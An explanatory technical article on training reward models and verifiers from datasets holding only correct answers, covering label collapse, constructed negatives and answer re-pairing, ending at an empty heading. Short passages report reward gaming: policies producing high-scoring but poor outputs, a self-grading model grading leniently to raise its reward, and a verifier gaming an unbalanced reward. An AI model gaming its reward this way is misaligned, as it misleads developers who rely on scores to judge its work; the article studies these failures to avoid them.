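# Building training sets for reward models and verifiers from data that contains only correct examples

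## What reward models and verifiers learn from, and why wrong answers are often missing

A reward model is a model trained to take a task and an answer and return a numerical score for how good the answer is. The task can be a question, an instruction or a command to a robot, and the answer can be a paragraph, a program or a video of the robot's attempt. For text, developers usually start from an existing language model, add a small layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a single number, and train the result on examples of better and worse answers. A verifier is a reward model whose score is the probability that the answer is correct. The idea dates from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), in which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to judge solutions to grade-school maths problems.

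Some tasks need no trained scorer, because a program can compare a final number with the known one or check for a required format, and the result can serve as the reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) classes such checks as rule-based rewards. Many tasks have no such check. In analytical writing and financial analysis, for example, the criteria are hard to specify and acceptable answers vary widely, as *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) points out. Developers use a learned scorer for tasks like these.

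### Two uses of a score

One use is selection, often called best-of-N. A model writes N answers to the same task, the scorer ranks them, and the user sees only the top one. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each test problem and returned the one with the highest verifier score. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) then did slightly better than a fine-tuned model with 175 billion that answered once. More candidates helped up to about 400 per problem, then performance began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. The procedure is still in use. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) trains a small verifier to weight the votes among several answers that a compressed 7-billion-parameter model produces in parallel.

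The other use is reinforcement learning, where the score changes the model that produced the answer. That model is the policy: the model or robot controller whose outputs the reward model scores, and which training may push towards higher scores. Formally a policy maps states to actions. For a language model the state is the task plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The usual objective to maximise is

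$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $x$ is the task, $y$ the policy's answer and $r$ the score. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the policy as it was before this training, and $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is.

In a classical reinforcement learning problem, such as a board game, the environment supplies the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model taking over that role, but people have to build the model from data. Its mistakes matter more in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N selection, where a mistaken score spoils only one choice, because training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. The policy may end up producing outputs that score highly but are not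 good, which is called reward gaming. The benchmark study *RewardBench 2* (2025) partly supports this. Accuracy on the benchmark strongly predicted how well a reward model worked in best-of-N sampling, but it was necessary and not sufficient for good results in reinforcement learning.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists data selection as a separate use of reward models. Developers score many answers, keep the best and fine-tune the policy on those. This combines selection with training, so the scorer's errors still reach the policy.

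### Three forms of training data, and the loss for each

Training gradually reduces a loss, a number that is large when the scorer is wrong. The choice of loss depends on how the dataset records that one answer is better than another.

**A single answer, labelled right or wrong.** One of the problems on which Cobbe and colleagues tested their models concerns a kennel with three German Shepherds, which eat 5 kilograms of food a day each, and two Bulldogs, which eat 3 kilograms each. How much food does the kennel need for a week? A solution that ends in 147 is right and gets the label 1. One of the fine-tuned models arrived at 49, having counted one Shepherd instead of three and multiplied the number of Bulldogs, not their food, by seven. That solution gets the label 0. If $p$ is the scorer's probability that the answer is correct and $r$ is the label, the binary cross-entropy loss is

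$$L = -\big(r \log p + (1-r)\log(1-p)\big)$$

Only one of the two terms applies to each answer, depending on its label. With $p = 0.9$, the loss is about 0.11 if the answer is right and about 2.30 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Many implementations apply the loss at every token of the answer, using the same label each time. Cobbe and colleagues used the squared difference between prediction and label, and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

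One kind of training data pairs a preferred answer with a rejected answer to the same task. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on training chat models, the task is to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer says that molecules in the atmosphere scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the colour to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". An annotator picks the first, and the record contains the task, the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$, with no separate label for either answer.

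The loss for such pairs comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength $s_i > 0$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ at $s_i/(s_i+s_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can be any number, turns this into $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training maximises the probability of the choices that annotators actually made, which is the same as minimising

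$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal, about 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 higher, and about 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. Because the loss depends only on the difference, adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change it. Both answers belong to the same task, so the constant could even vary from task to task. A score of 3 from such a model therefore means "better than a 1 on this task" but does not by itself mean "correct".

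**A graded score.** For the dataset HelpSteer2, annotators rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness and other qualities. An annotator working this way might give the vague answer about the sky a 2 and the good one a 5. The scorer predicts the grade directly, and the loss is the squared error,

$$L = (\hat{g} - g)^2$$

with $g$ the annotator's grade and $\hat{g}$ the prediction. Predicting 3 for an answer graded 2 costs 1, and predicting 5 for it costs 9. Reward models for robots use such scales as well: Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, score a robot's whole attempt at a task from 1 to 5 by how far it got.

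It is unclear which form is best, partly because few datasets have more than one form for the same answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared grades with pairwise preferences by releasing preferences for answers that already had grades. Where two answers had the same helpfulness grade, annotators still agreed on a preference in 45.5% of cases, so pairs record distinctions that a five-point scale loses. Still, a model trained on helpfulness grades scored 93.0 on the benchmark RewardBench, while a plain Bradley-Terry model scored 91.5, or 92.7 when the training gave more weight to strong preferences. Training on the grades first and then the weighted pairs gave 93.7. These gaps are small and come from one 2024 benchmark. The more practical finding is probably that preferences derived from the grades made poor training data for Bradley-Terry models, so it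 is better to collect data in the form that training will use.

Each form needs data that includes worse answers. Cross-entropy needs some labels of zero, and squared error needs some low grades, because a scorer trained only on correct answers can minimize either loss by giving every answer a high score. The Bradley-Terry loss cannot be computed at all without a rejected answer.

### Why so many sources hold only right answers

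Correct-only datasets pair every task with an answer accepted as right and include no wrong answers. They are common because most people who collect answers are not doing it to train a scorer, and wrong answers are useless or harmful for their purposes.

Instruction-tuning sets are the clearest example of missing wrong answers. Developers use them to teach a language model to follow instructions by training it to reproduce the recorded answers, so they leave out answers they don't want reproduced. Leaving out bad answers also keeps training stable. An objective that pushes down the probability of bad answers can increase without limit, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, and training on it can wreck the model. Without the bad answers, the objective has a maximum. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes ordinary supervised fine-tuning as this special case, with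 no negative examples and a reward of +1 for every remaining example. No Robots is a typical instruction-tuning set, with 10,000 instructions and answers by skilled human annotators. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots*, each record holds the prompt, an identifier, the messages and a category, but has no field for a rating or a rejected answer.

Robot data is also collected for imitation. An operator steers the arm through a task, and a controller later learns to copy the movements. Most large collections, including Open X-Embodiment, therefore consist mainly of successful demonstrations. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) reports that failed attempts are often thrown away or only coarsely labelled. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), however, lists newer collections that keep failures, such as RoboMIND, which includes about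 5,000 real-world failures annotated by cause.

Knowledge bases leave out falsehoods for a different reason, which is that there are endlessly many of them. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). Listing every city where Curie was not born would not be useful. Missing triples can't all be treated as false, however, because real graphs are incomplete and a missing triple may be a fact that nobody has entered yet. *How Many and How Much?* (Moon, 2026) calls this the open-world assumption.

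Textbooks contain worked solutions but seldom show students' mistakes, and the same is true of maths datasets written for machines. Cobbe and colleagues published GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 problems with human-written solutions, but had to generate wrong solutions separately before they could train a verifier.

An answer accepted as correct can still be wrong. When workers re-solved a sample of GSM8K problems after an earlier round of repairs, they still disagreed about the answers to 1.7% of them. When a scorer is built from correct-only data, errors of this kind become positive examples.

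### What makes these sources attractive all the same

The obvious attraction of data that contains only correct answers is its size. *MegaScience* (Fan, Wang and Liu, 2025) used an automated pipeline in which language models extracted about 946,000 questions and answers from 12,800 university-level textbooks. About 652,000 remained after duplicates, defective items and questions too close to existing benchmarks were removed. That is about ninety times as many as the 7,118 pairs of answers in the dataset by Wang and colleagues, who needed human judgments. They had a vendor send each pair to three to five annotators, then dropped the pairs on which the annotators disagreed too much or had no overall preference.

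Data that contains only correct examples also covers a wide range of subjects. The questions that Fan and colleagues extracted cover seven disciplines, including medicine and economics. There are also many expert answers in subjects where answers can't be checked automatically, and Cai and colleagues give the example of highly upvoted answers on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Training a scorer only on mathematics and code, where wrong answers are easy to identify, would leave out all of this data.

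The third attraction is that the labels are free. The correct answers have already been paid for, and the skilled writers who wrote No Robots were paid for theirs. A team that can derive wrong answers from right ones avoids a second round of human judgment, which is slow, expensive and noisy. Before any filtering, the annotators employed by Wang and colleagues agreed only moderately about which answer was better and by how much.

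### A running example

Suppose a team wants to train a verifier on 10,000 instructions, each paired with a correct answer. Of these pairs, 6,000 are open-ended. For example, one pairs the instruction "Write a short email declining a dinner invitation for Friday" with an email that does so. The other 4,000 are four-way classification tasks. One is to decide whether a customer's message, "My parcel was due on Monday and has not come", concerns billing, delivery, returns or a technical fault, and the recorded answer is "delivery". The No Robots dataset also has about 10,000 items, but only 350 of them are classification tasks.

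In a classification task, all the possible answers are listed, so if exactly one is right, knowing it also tells you which are wrong. An open-ended task, such as writing an email, has many good answers, but the dataset records only one, so a different email may be just as good.

The base rate of a set is the share of its examples labelled right, which here is 100%. A verifier trained on this set alone would label every input "right", a failure called label collapse. To prevent this, the team has to add constructed negatives, which are examples labelled wrong that it makes from the correct-only data rather than collects from real failures. Pairing the dinner instruction with an answer to another task, such as a recipe, creates a mismatched pair. An email that politely declines but mentions Thursday is a near miss, a plausible answer that is almost right, and the team might give it an intermediate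 label such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5.

Some constructed negatives will actually be correct. If another instruction in the set also asks for an email declining dinner on Friday, swapping the two answers produces two good emails labelled wrong. These are false negatives, which here means errors in the training labels, not in the scorer's verdicts. The wrong answers may also differ from the right ones in ways unrelated to correctness. If every damaged email is shorter than the original, the verifier can use length as a shortcut and do well on the training set without using the instruction.

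## What happens when every training example is labelled correct

If the team trains its verifier on the 10,000 pairs as they stand, label collapse will occur even if the training code has no bugs. Because every label is "correct", the easiest way to fit the labels is to ignore the input and always predict "correct".

### One adjustable number is enough

The last layer of a typical verifier computes $z = w \cdot h + b$. Here $h$ is the list of numbers with which the language model represents the task and answer, $w$ is a list of weights, and $b$ is the bias, a single number that is the same for every input. The verifier's probability is $\sigma(z)$. With every label equal to 1, the second term of the cross-entropy loss disappears, which leaves

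$$L = -\log \sigma(z), \qquad \frac{dL}{dz} = \sigma(z) - 1$$

The derivative is negative at every value of $z$, so each training example pushes its score up, whatever it contains. The bias is part of every score, so all 10,000 examples push it up too, and raising it can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. With $w$ at zero, the loss is 0.693 at $b = 0$, 0.127 at $b = 2$ and 0.007 at $b = 5$. At $b = 5$, the verifier gives every input a 99.3% probability of being correct. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 reaches this value of $b$ in about 150 steps.

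In practice $w$ will not stay at zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ is $(\sigma(z)-1)\,h$, so the first updates move $w$ towards the average representation of the training examples. A real verifier trained this way may therefore give gibberish a somewhat lower score, since gibberish doesn't resemble the training examples. A recipe given in reply to the dinner instruction is ordinary, well-formed text and gets no such penalty. Removing the bias wouldn't help much, because any component that the representations share can also be used to raise every score.

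Squared error has the same problem, because a scorer that always predicts 5 has zero loss if every grade is 5. The pairwise loss needs a rejected answer, and using the correct answer as both the chosen and the rejected one doesn't help, because the score difference is always zero, the loss stays at 0.693 and the two gradients cancel. One advantage of pairwise training is that the bias cancels out of the score difference, so it cannot lower the loss. If the pairwise loss falls well below 0.693, the scorer has therefore found some difference between the chosen and rejected answers, though not necessarily correctness.

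*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) calls a reward model a verifier with margin $\delta > 0$ if it scores correct answers at least $\delta$ higher than incorrect answers to the same task. A model that gives every answer the same score has a margin of zero, so it does not meet this definition.

### Why validation misses it, and what happens in use

Suppose a team tests its verifier on 1,000 held-out pairs. All 1,000 answers are right and the verifier approves all of them, so its measured accuracy is 100%. A verifier can make two kinds of mistake, rejecting a right answer and approving a wrong one, and this test can only detect the first. The share of wrong answers approved is undefined because the test set contains no wrong answers, and holding out more pairs from the same source doesn't fix this.

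The failure becomes visible when the team uses the scores to select answers. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, derive a ceiling for best-of-N with a scorer that only approves or rejects. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's answers that are right and $\alpha$ the share of wrong answers that the scorer approves. If it approves all the right ones, then as N grows the chance of selecting a right answer approaches

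$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

For a policy that is right 40% of the time, the ceiling is 87% at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 57% at $\alpha = 0.5$. At $\alpha = 1$ it is 40%, the same as picking at random.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms subtract the average score of a group of answers to the same task, so only differences within the group count. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that if the scorer's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, the remaining signal is proportional to 1 minus the share of wrong answers it approves minus the share of right answers it rejects. A scorer that approves everything gives $1 - 1 - 0 = 0$, so the policy learns nothing from it.

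An almost constant scorer may be worse than a perfectly constant one. Some algorithms, including the one used in *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026), subtract the group's mean score and then divide by its standard deviation. Two answers with scores of 0.9930 and 0.9934 then count as −1 and +1, as if the scores had been 0 and 1. The tiny differences that remain after collapse can come from length or style, and dividing by the standard deviation makes them affect training as strongly as large differences would.

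### The name, and the same failure in anomaly detection

"Label collapse" is a descriptive phrase that other authors use for other things. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) apply it to language models that see a few labelled examples in a prompt and then give the same label whatever the query. All five models they tested did this with some label words even when the examples were evenly balanced, so one-sided data cannot explain it. Given "circle" and "square" as the two labels, all five answered "circle" almost every time. In about three quarters of the collapsed cases, the model favoured the winning word before seeing any examples.

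*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes an "always-yes collapse" in a model that both writes answers and grades them. Such a model can raise its reward by grading more leniently, without writing better answers. Training it without a safeguard lowered its score on IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following, by about 19 points within 400 steps.

The closest parallel is older. In one-class classification, a detector learns from normal examples only and then has to flag abnormal ones, such as unusual readings from a machine. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, introduced a method called Deep SVDD, which trains a network $\phi$ to map normal examples close to a fixed centre $c$. Leaving out a penalty on large weights, the loss is

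$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \phi(x_i) - c \rVert^2$$

and an input that lands far from $c$ counts as abnormal. Ruff and colleagues proved that a bias term in any hidden layer allows a trivial solution. Set that layer's weights to zero, and its output no longer depends on the input. The bias and the later layers can then send everything to $c$, for a loss of zero. They called this hypersphere collapse, since the sphere that encloses the data shrinks to a point. Letting the training choose $c$ opens the way to the same result, with all weights at zero.

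To prevent this, they removed the network's bias terms and fixed the centre before training at the untrained network's average output. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) objected that a network without bias terms may learn poorer features. It proposed training the network at the same time on classification tasks with random labels, which a network that maps every input to one point cannot solve. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists this collapse first among the weaknesses of basic Deep SVDD.

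These remedies probably don't remove the need for wrong answers when training a verifier. A one-class detector that avoids collapse measures how unusual an input is, which works when faults look unusual. It would probably miss the error in the email that declines dinner on Thursday instead of Friday, because that email looks normal.

### What the wrong answers determine

Now add constructed negatives, $k$ of them for every correct example. Let $p_+$ be the probability of a particular task and answer among the correct examples, and $p_-$ its probability among the negatives. If the scorer gives this pair the score $s$, the pair contributes to the average loss in proportion to

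$$-\big(p_+ \log s + k\,p_- \log(1-s)\big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives $p_+/s = k\,p_-/(1-s)$, and therefore

$$s^* = \frac{p_+}{p_+ + k\,p_-}$$

This is the best possible score under cross-entropy, and a flexible enough model approaches it with enough data. Label collapse is the case $k = 0$, where the formula gives 1 for every pair that occurs in the data.

Correctness itself appears nowhere in the formula. The score measures how much more typical a pair is of the correct examples than of the negatives that the team happened to choose. Take the dinner instruction, and suppose that only three answers to it ever occur. Among the correct examples, 98% are good emails and 2% are emails that say Thursday, which got in by mistake. The team considers two kinds of negatives:

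- Mismatched pairs: 99% are recipes, and 1% are good emails written for another instruction about dinner on Friday.
- Damaged emails: 90% say Thursday, and 10% are still good because the damage missed its target.

If the instruction is equally common among correct examples and negatives, the best scores are as follows.

| Answer | Mismatched, k = 1 | Damaged, k = 1 | Half of each, k = 1 | Half of each, k = 4 |
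|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good email | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Email that says Thursday | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Recipe | 0.00 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the only negatives are mismatched pairs, the Thursday email outscores the good one, because it occurs a few times among the correct examples and never among the negatives. A real network would give the two emails similar scores, since they look alike, but that is no better for a team that needs to tell them apart. In effect, the verifier has learned to judge whether a response belongs to the task rather than whether it is correct. If the only negatives are damaged emails, the recipe's score is undefined and depends on how the verifier happens to generalise.

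The last column shows the effect of adding more negatives. Raising $k$ from 1 to 4 lowers the good email's score from 0.95 to 0.82, although the email is as good as before. The best $z$ is $\log(p_+/p_-) - \log k$, so changing $k$ shifts every $z$ by the same amount and doesn't change their order. The team can correct for that shift afterwards, but it can't fix a poor choice of negatives this way.

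### A test on robot videos

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of leaving out constructed negatives when training reward models for robots. Their full training set had two parts. The first contained videos from Open X-Embodiment, which they treated as successes and graded 5, and negatives they made from these by rewriting the instruction or cutting the video short. The second was RoboArena, a collection of real successes and failures graded by people. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the full set and on two reduced versions. The table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the predicted and true grades on a scale of 1 to 5.

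| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Full set | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any constructed negatives | 1.450 | 0.797 |

In the middle column, the model trained without constructed negatives did much worse than the untrained model. The model trained with rewritten instructions alone also did slightly worse than the untrained one.

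The last column shows no such gain. On RoboArena's natural failures, the three trained models scored about the same, and the one trained without constructed negatives was marginally the best. The overall figure weights the benchmark's 23 subsets equally, so RoboArena's 1,000 test episodes account for only 1/23 of it. The other 22 subsets come from Open X-Embodiment, and their failures were made by the same pipeline as the training negatives. A person checked every test example and discarded those with an unjustified grade, which makes the labels trustworthy but does not make the failures resemble those of real robots. Some of the gain in the middle column may just come from training on the same pipeline's output.

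There are also reasons not to rely too heavily on the last column. Even the most reduced training set kept more than 7,000 RoboArena episodes, so the model had already seen many natural failures of the kind in that test, and constructed ones could add little. For the same reason, this was not a case of total collapse. The model saw varied grades in RoboArena and only 5s in the rest of the data, so it may have learned to grade carefully in RoboArena's settings and answer 5 elsewhere, which would explain both columns. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to RoboArena's narrow coverage, since it uses a single type of robot.

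The missing experiment is to train a model with only constructed negatives and test it on natural failures. The closest is a trial on a WidowX robot arm, for which the training set held only successful demonstrations and negatives made from them. Reinforcement learning with the 8-billion-parameter reward model raised the arm's success rate from 5% to 50% on one task and from 10% to 80% on another. These results are encouraging, but Lee and colleagues did not repeat the trial with a reward model trained without the negatives, so we can't tell how much the negatives contributed.

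### Partial collapse when wrong answers are rare

A few wrong answers prevent total collapse, but a scorer may still approve nearly everything. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025), annotators checked 93,322 sentences in answers to queries from a Tencent search engine and judged 86.86% of them correct. A scorer that learns only this base rate gives every sentence 0.87, which cuts the cross-entropy loss from 0.693 to 0.389. By Bayes' rule, the best score for a sentence drops below 0.5 only if the sentence is more than 6.6 times as likely among the wrong sentences as among the correct ones. If the evidence in the text is usually weaker than that, the scorer rarely flags anything.

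A model that labels every sentence "correct" can still score well on common metrics. In Ma and colleagues' test split, 87.86% of sentences are correct, so this model would be 87.86% accurate. Its F1, which combines the share of items assigned to a class that belong there with the share of the class that was found, would be about 0.935 for correct sentences. The best of the five models that Ma and colleagues trained reached 0.929. F1 on incorrect sentences does distinguish the trained models from one that always answers "correct", which would score 0 while their best model scored 0.345. Ma and colleagues made it one of their two main measures. The imbalance also affected later training. When they continued with reinforcement learning and gave every correct verdict the same reward, F1 on incorrect sentences steadily fell. It rose only after they added a bonus for catching an error and a penalty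 for missing one.

Training data for verifiers that judge each step of a solution has the same imbalance. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) explains that annotators usually stop at the first mistake, so a solution supplies at most one step labelled wrong, however many right steps come before it. In PRM800K, a widely used dataset, only 14.2% of whole solutions are correct but 73.1% of steps are, according to Agrawal and colleagues. One step verifier in their comparison, Qwen-PRM-7B, recognised 95% of right steps but only 31% of wrong ones.

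Agrawal and colleagues attribute this lean to the imbalance combined with the cross-entropy loss, but that is probably only part of the explanation. In their comparison, GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, leaned the same way (83% against 58%), while GenPRM-7B, another step verifier, leaned the other way (52% against 74%).

One response is to collect more wrong examples. In *PSPO* (2024), Li, Liang and colleagues found that most of their reasoning steps from GPT-3.5 were right, so they added steps from other models, such as Abel-7B, to balance the labels. Too many wrong examples can also cause problems. *Critique to Verify* (2025) reports that a verifier trained by reinforcement learning gamed its reward when about 75% of the examples were wrong, while training on balanced data was fairly stable. Presumably, the verifier could earn a high reward on the unbalanced data by answering "wrong" every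 time.

### Signs to look for

Several symptoms are cheap to check, and most need few new labels or none:

- The cross-entropy loss drops close to zero early in training, and the scores of all examples rise together.
- Accuracy on the validation set equals the base rate.
- The scores hardly vary. It is better to look at $z$ than at the probability, because values of 4 and 8 both come out as roughly 1.
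- The score barely moves when the dinner email is paired with an unrelated instruction, or when the answer is left blank.
- Accuracy on wrong answers is far below accuracy on right ones. *S²R* (2025) reports the two separately for this reason, and a few dozen wrong answers written by hand are enough for a first look.
- Best-of-N selection does no better than a random pick from the same N answers.
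- In reinforcement learning, the average reward is close to its maximum from the first step.

A balanced test set helps, but accuracy alone can still mislead. When half the answers are right and half are wrong, a scorer that gives every answer the same label and one that guesses at random both get about 50%. They can be distinguished by the share of answers each one labels as right.

A team can also check whether the scorer has lost the information or merely shifted all its scores upwards. Guo and Yuan tested this on their prompted models by subtracting the average log-odds, the counterpart of $z$, from each prediction. This rebalanced the two labels in all 45 collapsed cases and restored accuracy in 36 of them. In the other nine, the predictions held no information about the query. For a verifier, the equivalent check is whether right answers still score higher than wrong answers to the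 same task. If they do, raising the threshold may be enough. Otherwise, the team has to retrain the verifier with wrong answers in the data.

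## Pairing tasks with answers written for other tasks

Mismatched pairs, such as the dinner instruction paired with a recipe, are the easiest way to add wrong answers to a correct-only dataset because they need no new text. They prevent label collapse, but what else the model learns from them depends on which answer each task receives.

**Random re-pairing** keeps the column of tasks fixed, shuffles the column of answers, and redoes any row where a task got its own answer back. One shuffle of the running example gives 10,000 negatives, or $k = 1$ for each correct example, and four shuffles give $k = 4$. Each task and each answer then appears once with the label "right" and $k$ times with the label "wrong", so a classifier that reads only the tasks or only the answers can't beat the base rate. The scorer therefore can't rely on length or tone alone and has to compare the two texts to fit the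 labels.

**In-batch re-pairing** happens during training. It combines every task in a batch of $B$ examples with all $B$ answers and treats only the $B$ original pairs as right. A batch of 32 yields 32 right pairs and 992 wrong ones. The team doesn't have to build or store any negatives, but the scorer has to process all 1,024 combinations, so the compute per batch grows with the square of the batch size.

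**Similar-task re-pairing** borrows the answer from a task that resembles the first one. An embedding model turns each task into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how alike the tasks are. If the cosine is too low, the result is close to a random re-pairing. If it is too high, the two tasks may ask for the same thing. (With robot data, teams usually keep the video fixed and change the instruction.)

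### What random re-pairing teaches

The formula for the best possible score, $p_+/(p_+ + k\,p_-)$, takes a simple form here. Among the correct examples, a task $x$ and its own answer $y$ occur together with probability $p_+ = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. A random re-pairing draws the two independently, so $p_- = p(x)\,p(y)$. The factor $p(x)$ cancels, which leaves

$$s^* = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x) + k\,p(y)}, \qquad z^* = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)} - \log k$$

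where $z$ is again the score before $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. The log ratio is known as pointwise mutual information. It is high when the answer is much more common with this task than in the dataset as a whole. By Bayes' rule it also equals $\log p(x \mid y)/p(x)$, which measures how much easier the task is to guess once you have read the answer. An email that declines dinner on Thursday gives away the dinner instruction almost as well as the correct email does. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, derive the same ratio for pairwise training, up to scale and an added constant, and describe the result as "a score of topic association".

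The table gives scores for three answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?": "Canberra", "Sydney" and a sentence about how cells produce energy. Suppose a large dataset contains the question many times and 1% of the recorded answers to it are the common mistake "Sydney". This share and the others in the table are invented. The scores follow from the formula with $k = 1$, and in the last column the share among similar questions replaces $p(y)$.

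| Answer | Share for this question | Share in whole dataset | Share for similar questions | Score, random re-pairing | Score, similar-task re-pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 99% | 0.01% | 2% | 0.9999 | 0.98 |
| "Sydney" | 1% | 0.02% | 20% | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Sentence on cells | 0% | 0.01% | 0% | 0.00 | undefined |

After random re-pairing, the verifier gives "Sydney" a 98% probability of being correct, because "Sydney" is 50 times as common with this question as in the whole dataset. It still ranks "Canberra" higher, with a log ratio of 9.2 against 3.9, so best-of-N selection might work where a threshold fails. But the ranking can also be wrong, because any answer that occurs only with this question gets the largest possible ratio, $1/p(x)$, whether or not it is correct. A mistake recorded once, such as "Canberra, in Victoria", would outscore "Canberra", which also answers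 other questions.

Cleaning the data helps less than it should. If nobody had recorded "Sydney" for this question, that answer's ideal score would be zero. But the scorer has to learn that from the negatives, and a random re-pairing joins this question to "Sydney" only once in 5,000 draws. The scorer can also fit nearly all of the training data by checking only whether the task and answer share a topic. Suppose it does this on a dataset that covers 100 equally common topics. Every correct pair passes, and so do 1% of the re-pairings. With $k = 1$, this scorer is 99.5% accurate on the training set and cuts the loss from 0.693 to 0.028. Only the remaining 4% of the loss can train it to reject Sydney as the capital.

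Li and colleagues tried mismatched pairs on images. They trained a small scoring layer on top of a frozen vision-language model, using an image's own web caption as the right answer and another image's caption as the wrong one. Accuracy on the training data reached 99%. But on Multimodal RewardBench, which compares a scorer's choices with human labels, the trained scorer did worse than the untrained model, and so did a version in which they fine-tuned the whole model. They attribute this to a shortcut based on length and style. On the part of the benchmark most sensitive to length, the scorer picked the right answer 22.4% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

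This can happen even though length alone can't predict the label in randomly re-paired data, because a feature that doesn't help in training can still end up with a nonzero weight, and nothing in their objective pushes the weight on length towards zero. Their final recipe takes only 15% of its negatives from other images' captions and makes the rest by altering the correct caption.

### When the borrowed answer is right

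Some re-pairings produce good answers with the label "wrong". For classification tasks the rate is easy to compute. Suppose that label $i$ is the right answer for a share $q_i$ of the tasks. A random task has label $i$ with probability $q_i$, and so does the answer it borrows, so the probability that they agree is

$$P(\text{accidentally right}) = \sum_i q_i^2$$

If the four labels in the running example are equally common, a shuffle of the 4,000 classification tasks gives about 1,000 false negatives. With shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the number rises to about 1,200.

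These errors lower the scores of correct pairs. Suppose 100 tasks with two balanced labels are shuffled once. The correct pairs are then the 100 originals, marked correct, and about 50 re-pairings, marked wrong. Nothing distinguishes the two groups, so the scorer's best estimate for every correct pair is $100/150 = 2/3$. In general, after $k$ shuffles, the best score for a correct pair whose label has share $q$ is $1/(1 + kq)$, while the best score for a wrong pair is zero.

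| Labels | Re-pairings accidentally right | Score of a correct pair, k = 1 | Score of a correct pair, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, balanced | 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Four, balanced | 25% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Two, split 90/10 | 82% | 0.53 (common), 0.91 (rare) | 0.22 (common), 0.71 (rare) |

As long as the scorer can identify the right label, the right answer still scores higher than the wrong one for the same task. But with two balanced labels and $k = 4$, even right answers score below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 rejects everything.

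Unbalanced labels cause a worse problem when the correct answer is uncertain. Suppose that 90% of messages are ordinary and 10% are spam, and that one message is 60% likely to be ordinary. The ratio for "ordinary" is $0.6/0.9 = 0.67$ and the ratio for "spam" is $0.4/0.1 = 4$. With $k = 1$ the scores are 0.40 and 0.80, so the verifier gives the higher score to the answer that is probably wrong. Dividing by $p(y)$ raises the scores of rare answers, here by enough to outweigh the evidence in the message.

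The team could discard re-pairings in which the two labels agree. For classification tasks, using the other listed options as the wrong answers is simpler than shuffling.

The same arithmetic applies to open-ended tasks, which have no fixed list of labels, when one answer suits many tasks. Suppose that "Thanks, we are looking into this and will write again tomorrow" is the right reply to 20% of the messages in a customer-service dataset, and is the recorded answer to every message in that 20%. With one re-pairing per task, the reply scores 0.83 on those messages. With 31 in-batch negatives, it scores $1/(1 + 31 \times 0.2) = 0.14$, while a specific reply that suits one message in 10,000 still scores 0.997 on that message. The team may want bland replies to score lower, but the effect is harmful if the generic reply is a refusal of a dangerous request or an admission that a question has no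 known answer. A team that wants its verifier to approve such answers should leave them out of the shuffle, or pair them only with tasks that clearly deserve a proper answer.

### A reward model trained on raw web text

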